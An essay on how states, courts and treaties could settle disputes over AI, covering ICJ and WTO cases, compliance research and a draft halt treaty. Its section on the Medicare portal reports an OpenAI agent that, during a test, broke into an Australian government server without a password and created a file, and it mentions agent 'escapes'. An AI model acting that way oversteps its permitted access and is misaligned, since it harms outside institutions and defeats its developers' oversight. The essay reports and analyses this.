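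The court dismissed the cases against India and Pakistan by 9 votes to 7. In the British case the judges split 8 to 8, and the president's casting vote decided it. The dissenters had a good argument, because the two sides plainly disagreed about disarmament and the UK had spent two years contesting the claims. Judge James Crawford thought the public disagreement between nuclear and non-nuclear states was enough to show a dispute. The majority refused to count anything said during the case as evidence of a dispute, because otherwise a claimant could create one just by suing.

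Until February 2017, the Marshall Islands could have tried to fix this defect by writing a letter and filing again. The UK then changed its declaration, which now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part. It also requires a claimant to give six months' written notice before filing any case.

### What a case about an AI race would need

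A state that wanted to sue the UK over AI would first have to send it a diplomatic note. The note should name the conduct the state objects to, such as letting a developer run hacking tests without secure sandboxes, and the legal rule it thinks the UK has broken. Gambia sent Myanmar a similar note in October 2019 about the treatment of the Rohingya minority. Myanmar did not answer, and Gambia sued a month later. The court accepted that a dispute existed.

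The six-month rule makes a case against the UK harder to bring, because the UK can amend its declaration with immediate effect. The letter that starts the dispute would give the government half a year to exclude disputes about AI. A claimant could avoid this only if another treaty gave the court jurisdiction.

The claimant would also need to show that the UK had breached a legal duty. The Marshall Islands could point to Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the parties promise to negotiate disarmament. No comparable promise exists for AI, so the claimant would have to rely on general international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Under that ruling, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's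 rights. This rule could apply to a government that knew a developer's agents were breaking into foreign systems and did nothing. It fits an AI race much less well, because training a stronger model than a competitor's does not by itself violate anyone's rights.

The absence of competing states from the case would be another problem. Under a rule from the *Monetary Gold* case (1954), the ICJ won't decide a claim if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. Judge Peter Tomka applied similar reasoning to the Marshall Islands' case. He thought a dispute did exist, but that the court could not assess one nuclear power's willingness to disarm without hearing from the others. Britain could make the same argument about AI, since whether it should slow down depends a good deal on what the United States and China are doing.

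A narrower claim would avoid most of this. Suppose agents from a laboratory in London broke into a hospital network in Kenya, and British officials had known of earlier escapes. Kenya could claim that the UK had failed to supervise that laboratory, and the court would not need to judge anyone else's AI policy. (Kenya would still need a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction, because the UK's declaration excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth.)

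### Advisory opinions

The ICJ can also give advisory opinions on legal questions without needing the consent of the states concerned. States can't request these opinions themselves. The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask about any legal question. Other UN bodies and agencies need the General Assembly's permission to ask, and can ask only about legal questions within their own work.

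The court applied that limit in 1996, when it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful because the question fell outside the organisation's work. It did answer nearly the same question from the General Assembly, which had voted 78 to 43 to request an opinion despite opposition from Britain, France, Russia and the United States. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so a coalition of smaller states could bring a question about AI to the court even if the leading AI powers opposed it.

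The court answered a similarly ambitious question about climate change in July 2025. Law students in the Pacific began the campaign to put the question to the court, the government of Vanuatu took it up, and the General Assembly agreed on the request without a vote. The judges unanimously found that states have a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. An equivalent question about hacking agents would be easy to write: what must a state do to stop AI developers on its territory from causing serious harm abroad?

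An advisory opinion would not bind anyone, but it could shape later cases. In the 1996 opinion, the judges found unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion, and the Marshall Islands built its lawsuits on that finding. But the judges said they could not reach a definite conclusion on the hardest question, whether a state could use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The court might well do the same if asked whether a state may build a dangerous model because its rival is building one.

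The climate opinion took almost 28 months from request to answer. A request about AI should therefore focus on general duties and avoid naming models or numerical thresholds, which could be out of date by the time the court answers.

### China's complaint about chip controls

The United States and China have both accepted binding adjudication in trade. Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agrees when it joins that other members can bring complaints against it. China filed a complaint against the United States, known as DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. Developers need such chips to train frontier models, so this case is the closest that two leading AI powers have come to litigating over AI.

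The US trade representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists complaints under agreements on goods, services, investment and intellectual property. The goods agreement, GATT, requires a member to treat all other members the same and to publish its trade rules promptly. It also bans most export restrictions other than taxes. A licensing system aimed at one country is hard to reconcile with those rules, so the case depends mainly on whether an exception applies.

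GATT's Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations" and trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military. The United States reads "which it considers" as covering the whole provision, so that each country alone decides whether it meets the conditions. When Taiwan asked to join the talks on DS615, citing its 26% share of global semiconductor revenue, the USTR replied, reserving the US position that WTO adjudicators cannot review questions of national security. Kanth (2022) reports in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that China argues the United States is stretching the idea of national security too far.

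WTO panels, which decide cases at first instance, have rejected the American reading. They hold that a country has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but that a panel can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists. They have applied this test as follows:

- In 2019 a panel upheld Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, because relations between the two had broken down after 2014.
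- In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. This justified keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing its programmes.
- On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed DS615, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. They did not consider a worldwide glut of steel an emergency in international relations.
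- Later that month, a panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. Tension over Hong Kong was real, but the panel did not think it serious enough.

China's case on chips is weaker than the steel case, at least under the provision on military supplies. The United States can point to the use of advanced chips in weapons design and military AI, and the provision's word "indirectly" is broad. China would reply that the controls also block sales to companies with no military customers. A panel would have to decide whether the connection between the controls and military supply was plausible. It would probably not have to decide how capable Chinese models were or whether they were safe.

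Even if China won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and its Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. An appeal therefore stops a case indefinitely. The United States appealed against the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. Some members, including China and the EU, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

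DS615 never reached that stage. China asked for consultations, the required first step, and could have requested a panel after 60 days. It does not appear to have done so, and USTR still listed the case as "Pending" in January 2026. China may have mainly wanted to register its objection. It also has reasons to avoid a strict ruling on national security, since it has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which other countries need to make electronics.

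### Dispute clauses in AI agreements

The first binding treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in 2024. Article 29 requires parties to a dispute to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, which can include the regular conference of the parties. If the talks fail, neither side can use that article to take the dispute to court. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security, so many of the most important disputes between AI powers fall outside it.

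Most other international texts on AI create no legal duties. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) surveys UN efforts, including General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A state that ignores them may face criticism, but another state would have no breach to sue over.

The AI dialogue and incident-reporting channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 also fall far short of adjudication. They let officials contact each other after an accident, but they provide no third party to rule on a disagreement about what happened.

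The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, between Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, has a provision on AI and a procedure for arbitration between its members. But the members promise only to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. A government could satisfy that by holding a few workshops, so an arbitrator would rarely find a breach.

The UN's cybercrime convention would fit an incident like the Hugging Face attack better, although it is not about AI. It requires states to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate. Disputes go to arbitration and then to the ICJ, unless a state opts out. The convention opened for signature in October 2025 and takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it.

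The EU is the strongest example of a system in which one state can take another to court over AI. Its AI Act is ordinary EU law, so any of the 27 member states can take another to the Court of Justice for failing to apply it, and the court can later impose fines if the losing state does not comply. Governments rarely sue each other and usually leave enforcement to the Commission. They accepted the court as part of a much larger bargain about trade, money and movement, long before frontier AI models existed. States negotiating about AI alone would have much less to offer each other in return for accepting a court's jurisdiction.

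### The Medicare portal

Australia had a dispute of this kind with an American company in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent got the server to follow its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

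The two sides disagreed more about how long OpenAI took to report the break-in than about the break-in itself. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had needed the time before sending the email for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

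Australia could not have taken this to the ICJ. The court does not hear cases against companies, so Australia would have had to sue the United States, which has no standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. A state is also not automatically responsible for what a private company does, so Australia would have needed to show that American officials had failed in a duty of their own, for example by ignoring earlier warnings about OpenAI's agents. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence, and few governments would risk that relationship over a statistics portal.

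*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's Sam Altman. A government taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, but both appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. There, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and accepted that the company should have contacted government officials directly (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

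No court has considered the incident. Australia's federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at this stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A prosecution would have been difficult because the main Australian offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models took actions it "did not intend". LASST faces a similar problem under California's computer-crime law.

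The government chose to change the law instead. It accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Under that offence, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise developers for reporting incidents late or refusing independent checks of their models. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

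A developer that objected to such a penalty could challenge it in an Australian court, which would be binding adjudication between a state and a foreign company. The regulator might find it harder to collect the money. California's courts generally enforce foreign judgments for damages, but California's law on recognising foreign judgments does not cover fines, so the regulator would depend on whatever the company owned or earned in Australia. The Australian government is trying to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects this to give officials more "access and influence".

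## What happens when the stronger party refuses to take part or comply?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have each lost a binding case to a much weaker country, the United States to Nicaragua in 1986 and China to the Philippines in 2016. Both times, the stronger party boycotted the case and then rejected the judgment made in its absence. A country that won a ruling on AI against either power would probably meet the same response, unless it could impose serious consequences for defiance.

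### Nicaragua v. United States

In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours. The United States was already arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing government. On 6 April the United States tried to exclude disputes over Central America, with immediate effect, from its standing declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction. Nicaragua sued at the court three days later. The United States had promised in the declaration to give six months' notice before ending it, and the court held it to that promise. In November the judges accepted jurisdiction by 15 votes to 1.

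The United States argued fully against Nicaragua's case until January 1985, when it announced that it would take no further part. The International Court of Justice (1986) recorded that the United States filed no pleading on the merits and did not ask for more time. Nicaragua asked the judges to decide the case anyway.

On 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation, and said it would set the amount if the two countries could not agree. But the court refused Nicaragua's request for an interim payment of $370.2 million. It also did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' atrocities, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled the operations in which they were committed.

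Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives approved $100 million in aid for the contras, and the aid went ahead. Nicaragua then turned to the UN Security Council, which can enforce the ICJ's judgments. In October 1986, 11 of its 15 members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar but nonbinding resolution by 94 votes to 3.

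A group of Americans living in Nicaragua also tried to enforce the judgment in U.S. courts. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit ruled that private citizens could not do so, and that American law allowed Congress to fund the contras in breach of the judgment.

Nicaragua's government lost an election in 1990. The new government wanted better relations with the United States, which had pressed it to drop its claim for compensation, and it did so in September 1991. The court closed the case without setting an amount. Congress had ended military aid to the contras in 1988, but the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan explain that decision better than the court's judgment does.

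### The South China Sea arbitration

The Philippines began its case against China on 22 January 2013, according to *The South China Sea Arbitration*, the case page of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case. China had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 200 km from the Philippine coast. Both states belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose members accept compulsory settlement of many disputes when they join.

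China objected that it had filed a declaration exempting disputes over sea boundaries and land territory, as Wolters Kluwer's *Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal issues landmark interpretation of UNCLOS* explains. The Philippines had therefore framed its claims to avoid both subjects. It asked what rights to the surrounding sea the reefs and islands could create, regardless of who owned them. China refused to take part and called this its lawful right under UNCLOS, according to the award excerpt in Open Casebook.

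On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every claim. They found no legal basis for China's claim to "historic rights" to resources across most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights in the country's exclusive economic zone (the waters up to 370 km from its coast) and had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal.

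China declared the award "null and void". The Philippines did little to press it at first, because President Rodrigo Duterte wanted better relations with China. He called the award a "piece of paper", but his successor has upheld it. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, a study of how states respond to rulings, notes that China has occasionally let Filipino fishermen back to Scarborough Shoal. But in September 2023 the Philippine coastguard found a 300-metre floating barrier there and cut it loose. In June 2024 Chinese coastguards carrying knives and axes stopped Philippine navy boats at another reef, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal.

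Other countries can still cite the award. In 2020 the United States adopted much of the award's reasoning as official policy, although it has never joined the convention. Such support makes China's conduct more damaging to its diplomatic relations, but so far China has been willing to accept the damage.

### Why a case goes on without the defendant

When a party fails to appear before the ICJ, Article 53 of the court's statute lets the other side ask for a decision. Otherwise, a defendant could undo its earlier consent by staying away. Article 9 of Annex VII to the law-of-the-sea convention sets a similar rule for arbitration. The absent state remains a party, and the ruling binds it.

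Under both rules, though, judges must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law before ruling for the party that appeared. In practice, they look for the absent party's arguments themselves. The ICJ drew on a report about Nicaragua that the US State Department had published but never submitted to the court. The South China Sea arbitrators treated a Chinese position paper as an objection to jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on it. They also appointed their own experts on coral reefs, navigation and seabed mapping.

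A party that stays away still loses influence over who decides the case and what evidence they hear. In the South China Sea case, each side could have chosen one of the five arbitrators and had a say in three others. China chose nobody, so the president of the law-of-the-sea tribunal, a Japanese former diplomat, appointed four of the five. In the Nicaragua case, the American judge Stephen Schwebel argued in dissent that the court had overlooked evidence of Nicaragua's own support for rebels in El Salvador. If they had attended, American lawyers could have presented that evidence and cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses.

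A government may accept these disadvantages because staying away lets it say that it never recognised the court's authority. Non-appearance was once common. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson, 2004) cites a count in its footnotes that ten of the 28 cases that reached significant stages between 1947 and 1987 involved some form of non-appearance or non-participation. The practice became rarer after the Nicaragua case, but Webb notes that Kenya, Venezuela and Russia have since failed to appear in ICJ proceedings.

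A government's refusal to take part would hinder fact-finding more in a dispute over an AI model than in one over a reef. Anyone with a ship or satellite can study a reef, but if the developer's government stayed away, the judges might have no access to the model or its logs. They could draw conclusions from the refusal, but only as far as the other evidence allowed.

### Who can enforce the result

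*Adjudication and the International Order* describes a system with no authority above states that can judge them or enforce rules without their agreement. The UN Charter comes closest to providing one. Article 94 obliges members to comply with ICJ judgments in their own cases and lets the winner turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. But the Council can decide to do nothing, and any of its five permanent members can veto action. The Council had never used this power to enforce a judgment, according to Llamzon (2007) in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*.

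The threat of Security Council action can still work against a country without a veto. In 1992 the ICJ divided a disputed border area between El Salvador and Honduras. Ten years later, after long delays in marking the border, Honduras formally complained to the Council. Llamzon reports that El Salvador became more conciliatory and the work sped up.

Article 94 covers only ICJ judgments, so it did not help the Philippines. A press release reproduced in Loren Legarda's *Ruling of the Permanent Court of Arbitration on the West Philippine Sea* calls the South China Sea award "final and binding", but the convention has no body to enforce it. The Philippines can protest, seek support from allies and take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations to China. But China's economy is far larger, so a trade fight would probably hurt the Philippines more.

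Outside powers can press the losing state to comply when the winner is too weak to do so. In 2002 the ICJ awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, and its much larger neighbour Nigeria initially rejected the decision. *Why Comply* (Jones, 2014) describes how the United States, France and Britain put pressure on Nigeria while the UN mediated. The two countries agreed on a handover in 2006. The European Union similarly gave Serbia an incentive to arrest the war-crimes suspects Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić by making Serbia's progress towards membership depend on cooperation. No outside power has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

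A stronger party that refuses to take part may also settle later when little is at stake. Russia seized a Greenpeace ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and boycotted the arbitration that the Netherlands brought over the seizure. In 2017 the tribunal awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million. Two years later Russia settled for €2.7 million, half the award.

Sometimes a government wants to comply but can't. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to carry out the ruling. The Supreme Court held that he lacked the power to do so, and in 2008 Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín.

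### How often states comply

Researchers have tried to quantify compliance since the Nicaragua judgment. Paulson examined 14 judgments and found that no state had openly defied one, although compliance with five was weaker than with the rest. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) goes back to 1923 and includes rulings by the ICJ's predecessor. Jones covered judgments up to 2010, and Webb has the most recent count.

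| Study | Rulings | What counted as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson | 14 ICJ judgments, 1987–2004 | Accepting the judgment as final and reasonably performing its obligations in good faith | No open defiance, 5 with weaker compliance |
| Mitchell and Hensel | 29 rulings on territory, rivers and the sea, 1923–2007 | Both sides accept the ruling and carry it out | 25 carried out, 3 more after further litigation, 1 not |
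| Jones | ICJ judgments on the merits, 1986–2010 | Anything short of a complete and lasting rejection | No open defiance |
| Webb | 20 ICJ judgments over about a decade | Paulson's definition | 5 full compliance, 4 partial, 4 none, 5 required nothing |
| Webb | 15 law-of-the-sea rulings | Paulson's definition | All but one apparently obeyed |

Webb's categories account for only 18 of her 20 ICJ judgments. Of the 13 classified judgments that required something of a state, 5 (38%) met with full compliance. This rate is much less reassuring than the older studies' findings, although some of the judgments were recent and states often take years to comply. The only law-of-the-sea compliance failure she identifies is the South China Sea award.

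Findings on compliance depend heavily on how researchers define it. Under Jones's test, a state that ignores a ruling for years and then complies has never been non-compliant. Paulson assumed compliance where he found little information and no public complaint. Webb counts Japan's response to the whaling judgment as no compliance because Japan soon started a new Antarctic programme. Another researcher might call it partial compliance, since Japan ended the old programme and planned to kill fewer whales in the new one.

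Researchers have disagreed about whether Nigeria complied with the Bakassi border ruling. Paulson put Nigeria's response among his five weaker cases. Another study counted it as non-compliance because it applied that label to any delay of more than a year. Llamzon considered compliance complete by August 2006, and Mitchell and Hensel recorded it as "yes".

A bigger problem is that states keep the disputes they care about most away from the court. Suppose a powerful state has ten disputes and would obey an adverse ruling in only four of them. If it accepts the court's jurisdiction only in those four, researchers will find 100% compliance, although the rate across all ten would be 40%. The six nuclear powers that did not consent to the Marshall Islands' cases never entered these statistics, because the court could not rule on those cases without their consent.

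Some cases also drop out later. According to Llamzon, Judge Shigeru Oda counted 28 cases up to 1999 in which the defendant had objected to the court's jurisdiction, and only 13 of them ended in a judgment on the merits. Jones leaves out 18 cases that the court rejected or that imposed no duty on anyone. That is reasonable when measuring compliance, but it excludes many of the defendants who resisted hardest.

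If willingness to be judged explains the good record, states should comply more often when both sides choose to bring a case. Published figures seem to confirm this. Llamzon quotes compliance rates of 85.7% for cases both states referred by special agreement, 60% where a treaty clause gave the court jurisdiction, and 40% where jurisdiction rested on standing declarations.

These percentages come from very few cases. Only 19 of the 105 cases filed by December 2004 came by special agreement, so 85.7% must be either 6 out of 7 or 12 out of 14. Paulson's list of 14 judgments shows the opposite pattern, with compliance problems in three of the five that came by special agreement and two of the other nine. But at least two of those nine required nothing from the loser, and 14 cases are also too few to settle the matter.

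Alter concludes in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* that "we know surprisingly little" about how international courts affect compliance. The figures show that states usually carry out rulings on borders and fishing grounds, but not what a major power would do if a court told it to stop training a model it considered vital to its security.

### Why states accept courts or avoid them

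Posner and Yoo (2005) argue that international tribunals work best when they depend on the states that use them. In their view, arbitrators whom the parties pick for a temporary panel will stay close to what both governments can accept, because otherwise they won't be hired again. Permanent judges, they say, can follow their own ideas of justice, and governments then ignore their rulings. Their evidence includes the compliance rates that Llamzon quotes.

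Helfer and Slaughter, in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that these figures are unreliable and that states keep creating independent courts, which they would be unlikely to do if independence made courts useless. Independent judges make a state's promise more believable because the state can't pressure them later. Governments can still restrain them, for example by narrowing the court's jurisdiction or declining to reappoint a judge.

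The two cases above don't settle this argument. The United States defied a permanent court, as Posner and Yoo would expect. China defied a temporary panel, which by their argument should have been easier to accept, but they could answer that China had picked none of the panel's members. The EU's Court of Justice is the best example of an independent court that governments obey. Posner and Yoo think it succeeds because EU members are closely tied politically and economically, and the United States and China have no such union.

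In "The Cost of Credibility" (2002), an article listed in *Economics of Public International Law*, Andrew Guzman gives a different reason for avoiding courts. When a company loses a case and pays $10 million, the other side receives the money, but nobody receives anything when a state breaks a ruling and loses $10 million worth of reputation. A dispute clause therefore makes violations less likely but increases the two states' combined loss from each one. They will agree to the clause only if better compliance is worth more than those expected losses. This helps explain why even friendly states often leave courts out of their treaties, especially when they expect accidental breaches or disputes over the facts.

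Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in anarchy*, ask the opposite question: why do states ever obey a court that can't punish them? They argue that a ruling can help states coordinate. Imagine that two countries claim an island. Each can insist or back down:

| | B insists | B backs down |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | A gets −2, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| A backs down | A gets 0, B gets 1 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

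Neither wants to back down if the other would do so first, but both want to avoid a clash. If a court publicly awards the island to A, both will expect A to insist. B is then better off backing down and getting 0 than clashing and getting −2. The court has created what game theorists call a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* extends the argument to disputes in which the facts or the meaning of a rule are unclear.

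This fits the good record on borders, where both countries often want a settled line more than every hectare. It also explains why vague rulings cause trouble. In 1997 the ICJ told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate over a dam on the Danube, and Mitchell and Hensel count that ruling as the one failure among their cases. But a ruling does much less to coordinate the two sides when one already expects to prevail. China had good reason to think that the Philippines would avoid a fight whatever the arbitrators said.

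A state keeps control over the outcome of a dispute in mediation but loses it in court. In "Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management" (2011), Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon argue that states give up this control mainly when an issue matters less to them or when other methods have repeatedly failed. On this view, the leading AI powers are unlikely to let a court decide their most important disputes but might let one decide narrow questions, such as who must pay for the damage an escaped AI agent causes.

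A government can also want less control over a decision than it admits. Llamzon suggests that Nigeria's leaders found it easier to give up Bakassi because they could blame a foreign court. No Nigerian politician would have wanted to sign the territory away in a negotiation.

### When would a stronger party consent?

Some of these arguments fit into a simple model. Two states dispute something worth 1. If no court rules, the stronger state expects to get 0.8 but lose 0.1 in the struggle, for a net 0.7. A court would award everything to one side, and the stronger state would win with probability *p*.

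If the stronger state must obey the ruling, going to court is worth *p* to it, where *p* is its chance of winning. It consents only if *p* is above 0.7, so it refuses a court that is equally likely to rule for either side, and even one that would favour it two times out of three.

Now suppose it can defy the court. It then returns to the struggle, still expecting 0.7, but pays a further cost *c* in lost reputation, trade or allies. Going to court is worth:

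*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.7 − *c*)

With *c* at 0.2, losing and defying leaves it with 0.5. An even chance in court is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is more than 0.7. The stronger state consents, and then defies the court if it loses. More generally, it consents when *p* is greater than *c*/(0.3 + *c*), as long as defiance pays better than obedience:

| Cost of defiance | What the stronger state does if it loses | It consents if its chance of winning exceeds |
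|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defies | 0% |
| 0.1 | Defies | 25% |
| 0.2 | Defies | 40% |
| 0.4 | Defies | 57% |
| More than 0.7 | Obeys | 70% |

When the penalty for defiance is low, the stronger state is therefore more likely to consent to adjudication but less likely to obey the ruling. If other countries raised the penalty, fewer cases would go to court, until the penalty passed 0.7 and the stronger state began to obey. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 would only make it more reluctant to go to court.

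The model assumes that the weaker state obeys when it loses. If it too carried on the struggle after losing, winning in court would be worth much less to the stronger state. The model also assumes that both sides know the odds, that neither is especially afraid of risk, that the case costs nothing, and that refusing to go to court does not harm a state's reputation.

The weaker state must also decide whether to go to court. Suppose it expects to gain 0.2 from the struggle but also loses 0.1 in the process, for a net 0.1. In an even contest before a court that both sides obey, it expects 0.5. If it knows that the stronger state will defy the court, it expects only 0.05, because it has an even chance of losing everything or winning a ruling that returns it to the struggle. It would then do better to stay out of court unless a favorable ruling also brought benefits worth more than 0.1, such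 as allies or a better bargaining position. Nicaragua and the Philippines both had reason to hope for such benefits.

If both states would obey the ruling, the stronger one consents when its chance of winning is above 70%, and the weaker one consents when that chance is below 90%. A court that both accept therefore has to favour the stronger state about as much as power already does, which leaves little hope that adjudication will protect weak states from strong ones.

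Courts can improve on the outcome of a struggle when they can divide what is at stake. If defying the court would lose the stronger state 0.2 of the total value, it obeys any award that gives it at least 0.5. A judge could therefore give the weaker side up to half, compared with the 0.2 it would get from the struggle. Judges in border disputes often divide the territory. A compromise is harder when the question is whether a government must stop training a model, although a judge could order conditions or a delay.

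The model also leaves out when states consent. The United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1946, decades before Nicaragua sued. A state that expects to be the claimant in some cases and the defendant in others can reasonably consent to all of them. Once it faces a particular case it is likely to lose, it has more reason to withdraw, as the United States did.

### How far this applies to companies

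A company normally can't refuse to be judged in a country where it does business. If it ignores a lawsuit, the judge can enter a default judgment, and American courts then usually treat the claimant's factual allegations about liability as true, which is much harsher than the ICJ's rule. A claimant seeking a default judgment against the US government, however, must still prove the case with evidence. A company can also appear but answer only some questions, as California says OpenAI has done with the state's subpoena. A judge can then order it to answer.

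A company rarely gains by defying a court in a dispute about money, because the court can simply seize the money. In the model's terms, the company has no struggle to return to. International tribunals' decisions on commercial claims can be similarly enforceable. Born (2012) criticises the common view that international tribunals can't make enforceable decisions, and national courts enforce most commercial awards.

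Orders about conduct are harder to enforce because a company can choose to pay the fine and keep disobeying. Suppose a developer would earn $60 million by releasing a forbidden model a month early. A fine of $1 million a day would still leave it about $30 million ahead, while $3 million a day would cost it more than it earned. If judges don't know how much the company would gain, they can raise the fine until it obeys. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for defying an order to build public housing in white neighbourhoods. The fine started at $100 and doubled every day. An appeal court capped it at $1 million a day, and the city gave in as the fine approached that level.

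X, Elon Musk's social media company, tried something close to non-appearance in Brazil in 2024. It refused to block certain accounts, closed its office there and did not name a legal representative. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the whole platform blocked. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's SpaceX, and took about $3 million from the two companies. X then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its fines. The platform was back online less than six weeks after it was blocked.

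Russian courts had much less success with Google, which had blocked Russian television channels on YouTube. The courts imposed penalties that kept doubling, and by October 2024 the total had reached about two undecillion roubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros), far more than all the money in the world. Bailiffs had seized the bank accounts of Google's Russian subsidiary in 2022, and the subsidiary then went bankrupt, which left Google with little to lose in Russia.

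A court's power over a foreign developer depends largely on what the developer owns or earns in the country. A developer that earns a tenth of its profits there would rather leave than obey an order that would cost it more than that. If it trained and tested its models elsewhere, it could leave and continue the conduct the court had ordered it to stop.

When the stronger party is the government, a national court looks more like an international one. Staton and Moore question the usual contrast between lawless international politics and orderly domestic politics, and the Anthropic rulings partly support them. The Pentagon obeyed the injunction from San Francisco even though the judge had no troops to enforce it. However, it kept Anthropic out of defence work under a second designation.

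A government can also take a company's side against a foreign court. In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Justice Moraes, accusing him of censorship and arbitrary detentions, and lifted them that December. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Even if an American AI developer paid a foreign regulator's fine, US tariffs could cost exporters in the regulator's country much more.

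## How would a treaty limiting AI settle disputes among its members?

Before anyone knows who will be accused of a breach, governments negotiating an AI treaty could agree on who will judge breaches and what a state loses by ignoring a judgment. The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would maintain the halt for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

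### Article XI, step by step

Two bodies would run the coalition. The Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, takes the political decisions. The Coalition Technical Body tracks AI chips, monitors training and tests models. Under Article XI, a dispute goes through these steps:

1. Any member can notify another of a concern, with copies to the Council and the Technical Body's director-general. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself.
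2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help "in adjudicating and clarifying the concern". It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council approves, the host must give access within 24 hours.
3. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
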